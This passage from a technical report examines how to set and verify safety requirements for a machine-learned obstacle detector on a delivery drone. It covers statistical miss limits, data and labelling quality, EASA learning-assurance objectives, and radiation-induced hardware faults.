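Correlation also reduces the value of test data. Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset*, a public collection for training and testing aircraft detectors, has more than 5.9 million images, over 200 times the number that Pai's calculation requires. More than half of them contain no flying object, so they cannot show whether a detector misses one. The images come from 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each, recorded at ten images per second. If each sequence counts as one independent sample, the dataset provides less than a fifth of the required number. The effective number of independent samples is probably higher, because the view changes within two minutes, but the image count alone does not determine it.

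### How far Pai's defence goes

Pai replies that the binomial model is used to write the requirements, not to verify them. He adds that random misses fall between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. In his view, a component that verifiably meets all the requirements will therefore meet the safety target, whatever the pattern of its errors.

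This holds because Pai's list of requirements includes the original limit of 2e-4 on whole signs. A detector that passes a proper test of that limit is good enough by definition, so the per-image limit adds nothing to the proof. Meeting the per-image limit is neither sufficient, as the table shows, nor necessary. A detector that missed every third image of every obstacle would fail the per-image limit of 0.1 badly but would never lose an obstacle under the 6-of-12 rule.

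The figure of 0.1 works best as a goal for the people who train the network, who need something they can measure every day. The safety case needs evidence on complete encounters. Hoeffding's inequality is of little use for this, because checking a limit of 1e-4 with a tolerance of 5e-5 and the same $\delta$ would require about 1.5 billion independent encounters. Other statistical methods need far fewer, but they must also count encounters rather than images.

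A better requirement would limit persistent misses directly. For the illustrative drone, it could allow the detector to miss every image in at most 5e-5 of encounters and, in the rest, to miss each image independently with probability at most 0.1. Each part contributes about 5e-5, and together they use up the limit of 1e-4. The encounters in which the detector misses every image would raise the average miss rate per image only from 0.1 to about 0.10005, so testers would have to look for them specifically.

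*The missing link* (2021), which deals with safety cases for automated driving, provides a framework for deriving such requirements. It identifies which patterns of missed detections are hazardous and uses a separate formula in each operating condition to link the error rate per image to the probability of such a pattern. Rain may blur many successive images, so a formula that suits dry weather can greatly underestimate that probability in rain. Separate formulas take more work because the engineer has to justify each one, and the conditions with the most persistent errors tend to have the least data.

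### False alarms

A detector can miss fewer obstacles by reporting them more readily, so a requirement that limits only misses can lead to a drone that brakes for false detections such as shadows. Pai leaves false detections to future work and admits that his requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for them.

The confirmation rule affects both missed obstacles and false alarms. The next table assumes, again for illustration, that the drone takes ten images per second, judges them in separate groups of 12, and wrongly detects an obstacle in 1% of images of clear air. The middle column gives the highest miss rate that would still satisfy the limit of 1e-4 per encounter. Both columns assume independent images.

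| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses allowed per image | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 340 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.000003 |

If errors on the images in a group are independent, requiring six detections nearly eliminates false alarms and still lets the network miss one image in nine. If the images all succeed or fail together, the threshold makes no difference, and every row allows 1e-4 misses per image and produces 30 false alarms per hour. A flapping flag or a reflection in a window can easily fool a network for a full second, so the false alarm rates in the last column are as doubtful as the allowed miss rates in the middle one.

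Competitions already count false alarms over time. AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, run on Amazon's images, had one ranking for detecting objects in single images and another for tracking them across images. The tracking software counts a track as a false alarm if at least one of its detections matches no real object, and the score is the number of such tracks per hour. In a sample log from AIcrowd, there were two false tracks in about four minutes of flight, or 30 per hour. Unlike a rate per image, a rate per hour can go straight into a fault tree.

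The illustrative tree above has no line for false alarms, although a needless manoeuvre can also end in a crash. If one in 10,000 of these manoeuvres did, a false alarm every ten hours would cause 1e-5 crashes per hour, the same rate the tree allows for missed obstacles. The designer would have to reduce another system's allowance by that amount. Frequent false alarms may also tempt operators to make the detector less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more obstacles.

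### Networks that output a number

A detector's answer is right or wrong, but a learned controller outputs motor forces, and a network that estimates position outputs a distance or an angle. These values are almost never exactly right, so the engineer must decide how large an error counts as a failure.

Average error is of little help in setting these requirements. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report sponsored by the FAA, examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway after touchdown. Its network estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading error from camera images. The test score is the sum of the mean squared errors of both outputs. For the network trained on all conditions, it rises from 2.7 under overcast skies to 15.7 at night. Night is evidently harder,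 but because the score mixes metres with degrees, it does not show how often the aircraft would leave the runway. The safety assessment names "hazardously misleading" estimates as a catastrophic failure condition, but the listed requirements do not set a maximum acceptable error.

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes a way to set one. It replaces the average error with an exceedance rate, the share of test samples whose error is larger than a threshold $\tau$:

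$$\text{exceedance rate} = \frac{\text{number of samples with } |\text{error}| > \tau}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

A threshold on the network's error makes each output either acceptable or unacceptable, so the failure probability has the same form as for a detector. The threshold comes from existing regulations or from a comparable conventional system where one exists. Otherwise, the engineer can divide the deviation the aircraft can tolerate by the largest factor by which the system amplifies the network's error. For example, a heading error of one degree that persists over 100 metres of flight pushes a drone about 1.75 metres sideways, so a drone with 3 metres to spare must keep its heading error below about 1.7 degrees.

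Dalla Corte would allow exceedance rates of up to 10% where the worst failure is minor and 5% where it is major, minus a margin for the difference between test data and real use. In the worst operating conditions, the limits are 15% and 7.5%. His invented example shows why he treats those conditions separately. The overall rate is about 0.8%, but it reaches 4.8% at night in poor visibility, which accounts for only 96 of some 7,300 samples. All these limits are far too loose to serve as safety targets on their own, as Dalla Corte acknowledges. He relies on monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to reduce the remaining risk. Unlike Pai, he does not derive the percentages from a fault tree.

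Some networks also estimate their own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses such estimates to reject outliers before computing the aircraft's position from points on the runway. A requirement for this design should limit both the errors the system fails to reject and the share of images it rejects. Without the second limit, a system could meet the requirement by rejecting every image, which would make it useless for landing.

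The requirement on a controller needs a further change. It should apply to the drone's motion, because the controller's outputs move the drone and so determine its own next inputs. A small error may correct itself a moment later or build up into an oscillation, and a test on stored data cannot show which. In the flights by Hegre and colleagues, motor commands differed more between simulation and reality than the flown path did, so a limit on the commands would have flagged a difference that hardly mattered. The network in He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* guides an uninhabited aircraft along a runway, so its requirement would naturally apply to the aircraft's motion.

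Tracking failures and departures from the flight envelope need separate limits. In a tracking failure, the drone strays too far from its planned path. It leaves the flight envelope when it reaches a speed, tilt or rotation from which the controller may not recover. Suppose each kind of failure is allowed to cause at most 1e-5 crashes per flight hour. If one in 100 excursions from the path hits something, the drone can stray once in 1,000 flight hours. Leaving the envelope nearly always ends in a crash, so the limit is once in 100,000 hours.

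Both limits should count excursions rather than individual outputs. At 250 commands per second, a five-second excursion contains 1,250 unacceptable outputs, and dividing an hourly target by 900,000 commands would produce a meaninglessly small probability per command. The requirement also needs a minimum duration for an excursion to count. The runway system studied by Paul and colleagues reports a failure only after its three position estimates have disagreed for ten consecutive cycles, which avoids alarms over momentary glitches. For a drone beside a wall, the acceptable delay depends on how far the drone can drift in that time.

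## Specifying conditions, data and development evidence

A measured miss rate applies only to the test conditions and can't be more accurate than the test labels. Developers therefore have to describe the operating conditions, collect data that match them and check the labels before anyone can claim a rate of one miss in 10,000 encounters. EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation, Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024), sets out what the agency expects of this work.

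### Writing down the operating conditions

EASA asks a company seeking approval to describe the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges. The company should also state when the range of one parameter depends on another. The parameters can include properties of the sensor, such as contrast or blur caused by vibration.

The table outlines a domain for the illustrative obstacle detector. All the figures are invented, and the profile divides conditions more finely than the three used earlier.

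| Parameter | Range | Joint limit | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 to 100,000 lux | None | Below 500 lux: 6% |
| Weather | Dry, or up to 4 mm of rain per hour | At most 10 m/s in rain | Rain: 5% |
| Speed | Up to 15 m/s | Depends on wire thickness | Above 10 m/s: 40% |
| Wire thickness | 3 mm or more | Under 14 mm only at lower speeds | Wires of any thickness: 1% |
| Background | Sky, buildings, trees, grass, water or road | None | Wires against trees: 0.01% |

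The joint limit on speed and wire thickness comes from geometry. Suppose each camera pixel covers an angle $\theta$ of 0.00035 radians, and the network needs a wire to be at least one pixel wide. The drone takes 1.2 seconds to collect its 12 images and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At speed $v$, the thinnest wire it can detect in time to stop is

$$w_{\min} = \theta\left(1.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}\right).$$

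The bracketed term is the distance the drone covers before it stops. The calculated limit on wire thickness is about 3 mm at 5 m/s, 8 mm at 10 m/s and 14 mm at 15 m/s. A network can sometimes detect a long wire thinner than a pixel, so developers should check this limit with tests.

A drone can't measure a wire it hasn't detected, so the operator has to choose a speed that suits the thinnest wire that may be there, which is about 5 m/s in a garden with a 3 mm clothesline. Gardens can still contain thinner wires that the domain excludes, so the safety assessment has to count encounters outside the domain as well. If the excluded wires make up one encounter in 10,000 and the drone hits every one, they use up the detector's whole allowance for misses, even if it misses nothing inside its domain. A monitor can detect fading light in flight, but not a wire that the camera can't resolve.

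Most of the shares in the last column also describe only one parameter at a time, so they don't show how often conditions coincide. Rain and dim light would coincide in 0.3% of encounters if they were independent, but in 2.5%, about eight times as often, if half the rain fell in dim light. Engineers need joint frequencies for any combination that makes the detector noticeably worse.

### Checking that the data cover the domain

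EASA asks for data that are complete, covering every part of the domain, and representative, containing each condition in the proportion expected in operation. These aims conflict when a condition is rare. A representative set of 10,000 encounters would contain about one encounter with a wire seen against trees, too few to measure the miss rate for that condition. Testers can collect extra examples of rare conditions, provided they then weight each condition's miss rate by its frequency in the operating profile.

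EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into cells and counting the data points in each. With five bands of light, four of weather, three of speed, four of wire thickness and six backgrounds, the illustrative domain has 1,440 cells. Thirty encounters per cell would total 43,200, minus those for combinations that the joint limits exclude. Adding a sixth parameter with three bands would triple the number of encounters.

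Checking pairs of parameters takes much less work, and EASA expects applicants to evaluate performance across every pair. The same domain has only 191 pairs of bands, and one encounter can cover ten of them. But a dataset can contain thin wires against trees, thin wires in dim light and trees in dim light, yet no thin wires against trees in dim light. If the detector fails only on that combination, checking pairs won't reveal the failure.

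Counting cells also can't reveal a parameter that nobody listed. EASA acknowledges that no one can codify every possible background in an image, and describes methods that work on the images themselves. Principal component analysis, for example, compresses each image to two or three numbers, so engineers can plot the dataset and look for gaps and clusters. Another method uses a function that accepts data from the domain and rejects other data. It takes little effort to test because it doesn't need labelled images.

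EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, compared methods for assessing data completeness. EASA reports that the project found engineers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. A major difficulty is getting reliable information about how often things occur in the domain. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities describes the project's work as practical methods and tools, and gives no minimum dataset size. An applicant who calls a dataset sufficient is therefore making a judgement, and should list the cells, counts and assumptions behind it.

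### Keeping test data independent

Developers use a training set to fit the network, a validation set to compare versions and a test set to evaluate the result. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two.

This rule is too weak for camera images. Suppose developers shuffle all the images from the illustrative drone and set aside a fifth for testing. Each encounter has 12 nearly identical images. For any test image, the chance that the other 11 are all in the test set too is $0.2^{11}$, or about two in 100 million. Almost every test image therefore has a near-copy among the images used for development, so the test partly measures memorization.

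Keeping each encounter in one set solves this problem, but the drone may photograph the same wire again on its next delivery, and those images could end up in a different set. Keeping all the data from a site or town in one set is safer. It also suits an operator who plans to expand, because the test then measures how the detector performs in places it hasn't seen.

Many vision networks start from a model that another organisation trained on a large collection of images. Unless the developers know what was in that collection, they can't show that it excludes their test images. They can avoid this problem by testing on new images from their own flights.

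A test set also becomes less independent as developers reuse it. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if they change the data or training after a poor test result. Suppose they try 20 versions of a detector, each of which misses one obstacle in 1,000, on a test of 3,000 encounters. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version scores perfectly. Choosing that version would make the detector look far more reliable than it is.

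### How labelling errors limit the measurement

Annotators, the people who mark the obstacles in test images, make two kinds of error. The much easier one to repair is labelling something else, such as a shadow, as an obstacle. A detector that correctly ignores the shadow then appears to miss an obstacle. If one labelled obstacle in 1,000 is really a shadow, these false misses alone occur at ten times the illustrative limit. But a detector that exactly met the limit would produce only about 11 apparent misses in 10,000 encounters, so someone can check each of them again.

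An obstacle that the annotators overlook is more dangerous, because the detector can miss it without the test recording anything. Let $u$ be the share of real obstacles that the annotators overlook, $h$ the share of those that the detector also misses, and $q_L$ its miss probability on labelled obstacles. Its true miss probability is

$$q = (1-u)\,q_L + u\,h.$$

If annotators overlook one obstacle in 1,000 and the detector misses a tenth of the overlooked obstacles, the second term is 1e-4. The detector then uses up its whole allowance even if it finds every labelled obstacle. A larger test doesn't reduce this term, because $u$ and $h$ don't depend on the test's size.

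A second annotator helps less than if the two annotators' errors were independent, because thin wires are hard for everyone to see. Labelling software has the same problem if it is a network with similar weaknesses. The best reference comes from outside the images. Testers can estimate $u$ by hanging wires at surveyed positions, flying the drone past them and counting how many the annotators mark.

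EASA lists annotation errors among the problems applicants should look for, but doesn't set a maximum error rate. For the illustrative detector, a developer should show that $u \times h$ is well below 1e-4 before treating a clean test as evidence that the detector meets its target.

### The W-shaped cycle

Engineers often draw conventional aviation development as a V, with increasingly detailed requirements down the left side and tests back up the right. EASA adds a second V for machine learning to make a W, and calls the whole process learning assurance. In the first half of the W, developers prepare the data, then train and verify the model. In the second half, they convert the model for the flight computer and verify it again.

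For a detector trained on labelled images, the core cycle has 48 objectives. Their codes stand for development assurance (DA), data management (DM), learning management (LM), implementation (IMP), configuration management (CM) and quality assurance (QA).

| Objective | What the applicant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DA-01 | Plans the process | Record |
| DA-02 to DA-05 | Writes requirements for the component, its domain, its data and its pre-processing | Record, with target values |
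| DA-06 | Describes the preliminary architecture | Record |
| DA-07 to DA-09 | Validates the requirements and passes new ones to the safety assessment | Record |
| DM-01 to DM-05 | Collects, labels and prepares the data | Record |
| DM-06 | Divides the data into three sets | Record |
| DM-07 | Checks coverage, proportions, accuracy, traceability and independence | Numbers and record |
| LM-01 to LM-03 | Describes the model, training requirements and training tools | Record |
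| LM-04 | Bounds the gap between development error and error in use | Number |
| LM-05 | Documents training and validation results | Numbers |
| LM-06 | Assesses changes that shrink the trained model | Numbers and record |
| LM-07, LM-08 | Estimates bias and variance, and shows that training is reproducible | Numbers and record |
| LM-09 | Measures performance on the test set | Number |
| LM-10 | Tests the model against its requirements | Record of passes and failures |
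| LM-11 to LM-13 | Checks sensitivity to changes in training, disturbed inputs and adverse conditions | Numbers |
| LM-14 | Checks the bound from LM-04 on the test set | Number |
| LM-15, LM-16 | Describes the final model and confirms that verification is complete | Record |
| IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Specifies and carries out the conversion for the flight computer | Record |
| IMP-06, IMP-07 | Checks that conversion and new hardware preserve the model's properties | Numbers and record |
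| IMP-08 | Repeats the test-set measurement on the converted model | Number |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Repeats the checks on disturbed inputs and adverse conditions | Numbers |
| IMP-11, IMP-12 | Tests the integrated component and confirms that verification is complete | Record |
| DM-08 | Rechecks the domain and datasets at the end | Record |
| DA-10 | Verifies every requirement on the component in the complete system | Record |
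| CM-01, QA-01 | Controls versions and audits the process | Record |

Only LM-04, LM-09, LM-14 and IMP-08 directly concern how often the detector fails. EASA wants the results of LM-09 and IMP-08 fed back into the safety assessment, but it leaves the applicant to set acceptable levels for many of the measures. Two companies could therefore meet all 48 objectives with detectors that have very different miss rates.

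### What a generalization bound can promise

Objective LM-04 looks like a way around the limits of testing. A network usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, and a generalization bound limits that gap, $G$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the gap stays below a stated value. For a training set of $n$ independent samples, EASA gives the example

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

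where $d$, the VC dimension, measures how complex a set of patterns the model family can fit. More data tighten the bound and a more complex model loosens it.

Suppose $d$ is 3,200, roughly the number of parameters in the small PX4 controller described earlier, and $\delta$ is 0.001. Even with 5.9 million independent samples, the bound is 6.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 5e-5, half the illustrative miss limit, would take about 30 trillion samples. If $d$ is one million, the same 5.9 million samples give a bound of 65 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

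EASA reaches the same conclusion, drawing on a 2020 study with Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aviation. For large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too loose unless the training set is unreasonably large. EASA expected MLEAP to help refine the method. For now, it points applicants to bounds calculated from the test set, so meeting LM-04 still requires testing. These bounds don't depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set. Pai's use of Hoeffding's inequality is one example.

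### Rules and standards at the end of 2026

Issue 2 is guidance and isn't binding by itself, but EASA said in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Issue 2 covers Level 1, in which AI assists a person, and Level 2, in which AI acts under human oversight, but excludes networks that keep learning in service. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that EASA will initially also refuse learned components that include items at development assurance levels A or B.

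EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and sets general requirements for Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework initially limits how critical AI systems may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related ones. A second proposal will connect these requirements to the rules for each field of aviation. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded.

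A delivery drone that avoids obstacles on its own, with nobody able to intervene in time, belongs to Level 3, or advanced automation. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists obstacle detection on delivery pads among the uses of AI in aviation, but EASA's guidance did not cover Level 3 until the proposed Issue 3, which was published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, a common way to produce controllers by training a network through trial and error. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, a separate oversight system could replace a watching human. That would help with unattended flight, but engineers would also have to show that the oversight system is reliable.

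The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, are jointly writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. At the end of October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The draft presented in 2025 covers uncrewed aircraft, but only for networks trained offline on labelled data and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

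The level of a drone's detector depends on how severe its failure would be, and the existing severity grades fit drones badly, so the cap at level C isn't enough to determine whether the detector qualifies.

The FAA has no comparable list of objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap as a set of principles for gaining experience with less critical uses first, and drones are among the suggested testbeds. Initial approvals will cover only networks that stay fixed after deployment. The roadmap contains no detailed rules for any level of criticality, so applicants and the FAA agree on the evidence case by case.

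The first example came from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Its small network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and is assigned level D, the lowest level that requires assurance. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can presumably use to generate correct answers for as many test inputs as they want. An obstacle detector has no such reference, so the Collins example does not address the hardest problems with data and labels.

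### Can process rigour replace a measured failure rate?

For conventional software, aviation already accepts a rigorous development process in place of a measured failure rate. The argument for treating a detector the same way is that its persistent misses come from mistakes people can look for, such as conditions with no examples in the data or a wire that every annotator overlooked. Correcting those mistakes makes the detector safer, even if nobody measures by how much. A rigorous process is also attractive when the target failure rate is too low to verify with any practical test. If a drone crashes, the development records let investigators trace the fault to the data behind it.

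All of this supports the claim that rigour reduces misses, but nobody appears to have measured how many fewer obstacles a detector misses when its developers work to level C instead of level D. Experience with conventional software is a poor guide because some of its most important checks don't carry over to neural networks. At higher levels, for instance, engineers must show that their tests have exercised the code's structure. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

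The draft standard combines both views. SAE International and EUROCAE say that a deployed model is software and therefore either correct or incorrect, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted errors. The second description fits a detector better, because a detector that misses one obstacle in every 10,000 encounters may be acceptable even though it isn't correct in the sense that a sorting routine is.

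The FAA has criticised the draft for emphasising the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. The six characteristics, most of which are measurements, are precision, behaviour inside and outside the domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

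The unknown relationship between rigour and failure rate also matters for the proposed Issue 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that a system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it makes operations safer overall, except where its failure would be most catastrophic. Without knowing how many extra failures the lower level would lead to, a regulator can't tell whether the safety benefit outweighs them.

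An experiment could partly answer this by having several teams develop the same detector at different levels and testers compare the detectors on new encounters. It could reveal differences between detectors that miss one obstacle in 100 or 1,000. It would provide little evidence about much rarer failures, for which regulators would most need process evidence in place of measurement.

The illustrative detector doesn't need to rely as much on process evidence in place of testing, because a large test could check its limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters. Process evidence is valuable here mainly for showing whether that test is valid. A function allowed one failure per billion hours would have to rely far more on process evidence, but EASA and the draft standard don't yet accept learned components at the levels such functions usually require.

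## The computer that runs the network: hardware failures and faithful implementation

A well-trained detector can still miss an obstacle if its computer breaks down, corrupts a number or finishes too late. The illustrative drone's fault tree therefore gives the computer its own allowance of 1e-5 crashes per flight hour. Hardware engineers usually express such small rates in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation), so the allowance is 10,000 FIT.

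### Building a failure rate from parts

The traditional method starts from a handbook that lists a base failure rate for each type of part. Engineers multiply each rate by factors for temperature, electrical stress, quality and environment, then add up the results for the whole board. For temperature, they commonly use the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions:

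$$\text{factor} = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right].$$

Here $E$ is the activation energy of the failure mechanism, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvin. If $E$ is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 85 °C fails about eight times as often as one at 55 °C. A computer with 4,000 FIT at the lower temperature would have about 32,000 at the higher one, three times the illustrative allowance. A blocked cooling vent can therefore affect the failure rate more than the choice of parts.

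Vibration cracks solder joints and loosens connectors, but there is no comparable formula for the rate, which depends on how the board is mounted and whether the rotors excite its natural frequency. A handbook's single factor for airborne equipment averages over these differences.

The best-known handbook, the US military's MIL-HDBK-217, lists base failure rates for parts from the early 1990s. In 2015, a US National Research Council panel on defence reliability advised against using it because its predictions were inaccurate. The predicted failure rates can be too high for parts that manufacturers have since improved, and too low for a board with a design or assembly mistake, because tables of parts don't cover such mistakes.

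Field returns avoid these problems but are scarce for a new computer. Two failures in 500,000 flight hours give an estimate of 4,000 FIT, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 480 to 14,400. Returns also undercount failures if nobody can examine computers that burned in a crash.

The illustrative computer has 4,000 FIT of permanent faults, and every one of them causes a crash. Radiation adds 20,000 FIT of raw upsets, meaning flipped bits anywhere in the chip, of which 5% are dangerous:

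$$4{,}000 + 0.05 \times 20{,}000 = 5{,}000\ \text{FIT}.$$

That is half the allowance. If 30% of upsets were dangerous, the total would reach 10,000 FIT and leave no margin.

### How radiation flips bits

Cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere produce showers of neutrons. When a neutron hits an atomic nucleus in a chip, the resulting burst of charge can flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation. This event, called a single-event upset, usually does not damage the chip, and rewriting a flipped bit corrects it.

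Air absorbs neutrons, so their flux (the number crossing each square centimetre per hour) rises with height. A common approximation is

$$\phi(h) = \phi_0\,e^{(d_0-d_h)/L},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the flux at sea level, $d_0$ and $d_h$ are the masses of air above each square centimetre at sea level and at height $h$, and $L$ is about 131 grams per square centimetre. The flux is about 10% higher at 100 metres than at sea level, four times higher at Denver's elevation of 1,600 metres and several hundred times higher where airliners cruise. A delivery drone's exposure therefore depends more on the city it serves than on its height above the street.

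Solar storms add to this background. According to UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, the storm of 11 November 2025 raised the neutron flux by up to 175% at Antarctic ground stations and about tenfold at airliner altitudes. A 175% increase would bring the illustrative computer to 6,750 FIT, still within its allowance. But the University of Surrey estimates that the storm was only about 2% as large as the largest on record, in 1956. An operator can easily ground a drone fleet during a large storm, but has to act quickly. Most of the radiation in November 2025 came in the first two hours, according to a presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

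An airliner incident two weeks earlier suggests that grounding flights during solar storms would not prevent every upset. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's accident investigators, describes an uncontrolled pitch-down of four to five seconds, probably during a switchover between two flight-control computers. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports 22 minor injuries. Airbus (2025) said its analysis found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian solar research centre, says the recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. An expert at the University of Surrey found the word "intense" puzzling because radiation was at normal levels that day. If a particle caused the pitch-down, it probably came from ordinary background radiation. The cause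 is hard to confirm because an upset leaves no trace once the computer overwrites the bit.

### Flipped weights and flipped activations

An activation is an intermediate value that the network calculates for one image and then discards, so a bit flip in an activation normally affects only that image's result. The illustrative drone needs six detections in 12 images, so one bad result rarely matters. A weight is a stored parameter, so a bit flip there affects the results for every later image until the computer reloads the weight.

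If the computer loads its weights only at take-off, a weight corrupted by a bit flip during a 30-minute flight stays wrong for 15 minutes on average. If the drone meets an obstacle every ten hours on average, it has about a 2.5% chance of meeting one in that time. Checking the weights every minute and reloading any that have changed would cut the average to 30 seconds and the chance to less than 0.1%.

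The size of the error also depends on which bit flips. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 produces about 1.7e38, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1e-7. In an 8-bit integer, a single flip changes the value by at most half the range.

### Beam tests and fault injection

Natural upsets are too rare to study on one chip, so researchers run chips in a neutron beam. They divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre to get a cross-section $\sigma$, in square centimetres. Multiplying by the natural flux, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level, gives the failure rate:

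$$\text{FIT} = \sigma \times 13 \times 10^9.$$

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues tested two NVIDIA graphics processors this way, running each network for at least 24 hours. They counted crashes and hangs separately from silent errors, in which the program finishes normally but its output has changed. They considered a silent error critical if it changed what the network detected or how it classified an object. Crashes and hangs outnumbered silent errors in every configuration.

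Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits so that the chip can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. In the most surprising result, switching it on reduced silent errors in YOLOv1, an object detector, by 21%, but the share of those errors that were critical rose from 8% to 61%. These figures imply about six times as many critical errors. Error correction has no obvious way of causing critical errors, so small counts may explain part of the rise. The researchers conclude only that it failed to reduce them. They point out that it covers memory but not the arithmetic and scheduling circuits, where one particle can corrupt a whole block of results.

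Flipping bits in software is cheaper than using a beam, but it can be misleading. In the same study, injecting single-bit flips into a later detector, YOLOv3, understated the share of critical errors by a factor of 3.5 in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 in 32-bit, compared with a mix of faults that included random values across 32 parallel threads. The mix came close to the beam results, but the match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers injected faults only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam.

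Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues publish only relative rates. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2022) gives absolute cross-sections for a neural accelerator built on a reprogrammable chip. The accelerator classified images 5,896 times in about three hours. The output changed slightly in 2,886 runs, and the classification was wrong in 46. The table converts these results to sea-level flux and sets them beside the invented figures.

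| Quantity | Illustrative computer | Measured accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw upsets | 20,000 FIT | About 940 FIT |
| Dangerous share | 5% | About 1% |
| Dangerous upsets | 1,000 FIT | About 11 FIT |

The illustrative figures therefore look cautious for a chip of this kind, even in Denver, where the last figure would be a little over 40 FIT. But the comparison is limited because the test counted wrong classifications rather than missed obstacles, and upsets accumulated between resets, so a run could contain several. The 940 FIT also covers only the memory the accelerator uses.

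Service experience on similar hardware is encouraging but weak evidence. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports no corrupted files on a satellite's NVIDIA Jetson computer after 12 months in low orbit. But the computer was off most of the time, and the researchers did not test its calculations.

### Upsets in a simulated drone

A wrong number in the computer does not always endanger the flight. In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) measured how such errors affect whole missions by flipping one bit per flight in a simulated drone's software. In each of four environments, they flew 100 missions without faults, 300 with a fault and no protection, and 300 with each of two protections. The table shows the share of missions that succeeded.

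| Environment | No fault | One flipped bit | With range checks | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 83% | 84.7% |

One flipped bit lowered the success rate by 2.7 to 9.7 percentage points. The illustrative 5% falls within that range, but MAVFI puts every fault into a calculation, and many raw upsets never reach one. The failures include both collisions and missions in which the drone found no safe path.

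The range checks raise an alarm when a value passed between software stages changes by an unusual amount. The autoencoder is a small network that learns normal combinations of these changes and raises an alarm for those it cannot reproduce. Either alarm makes the computer repeat part of the calculation. The autoencoder added at most 0.0062% to computing time, compared with 2.22% for the range checks, mainly because its alarms make the computer repeat only the control step. That step takes 0.46 milliseconds, while updating the obstacle map takes 289 milliseconds.

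Faults in planning and control did more harm than faults in perception. When a bit flip erased one cell of the obstacle map, the neighbouring cells still marked the obstacle. MAVFI's perception software is conventional code, so this may not hold for a learned detector. A detector that gives one answer per obstacle has no neighbouring cells to make up for an error. Hsiao and colleagues left out memory faults because they assumed error correction would handle them. They also left out faults in the processor's control logic, which the beam tests suggest deserves more attention.

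### What each protection catches

| Protection | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Single flips in the memory it covers | Arithmetic and scheduling errors | Extra memory, and up to 30% more crashes in the GPU tests |
| Range checks on activations | Very large values | Wrong values of normal size | A comparison for each value |
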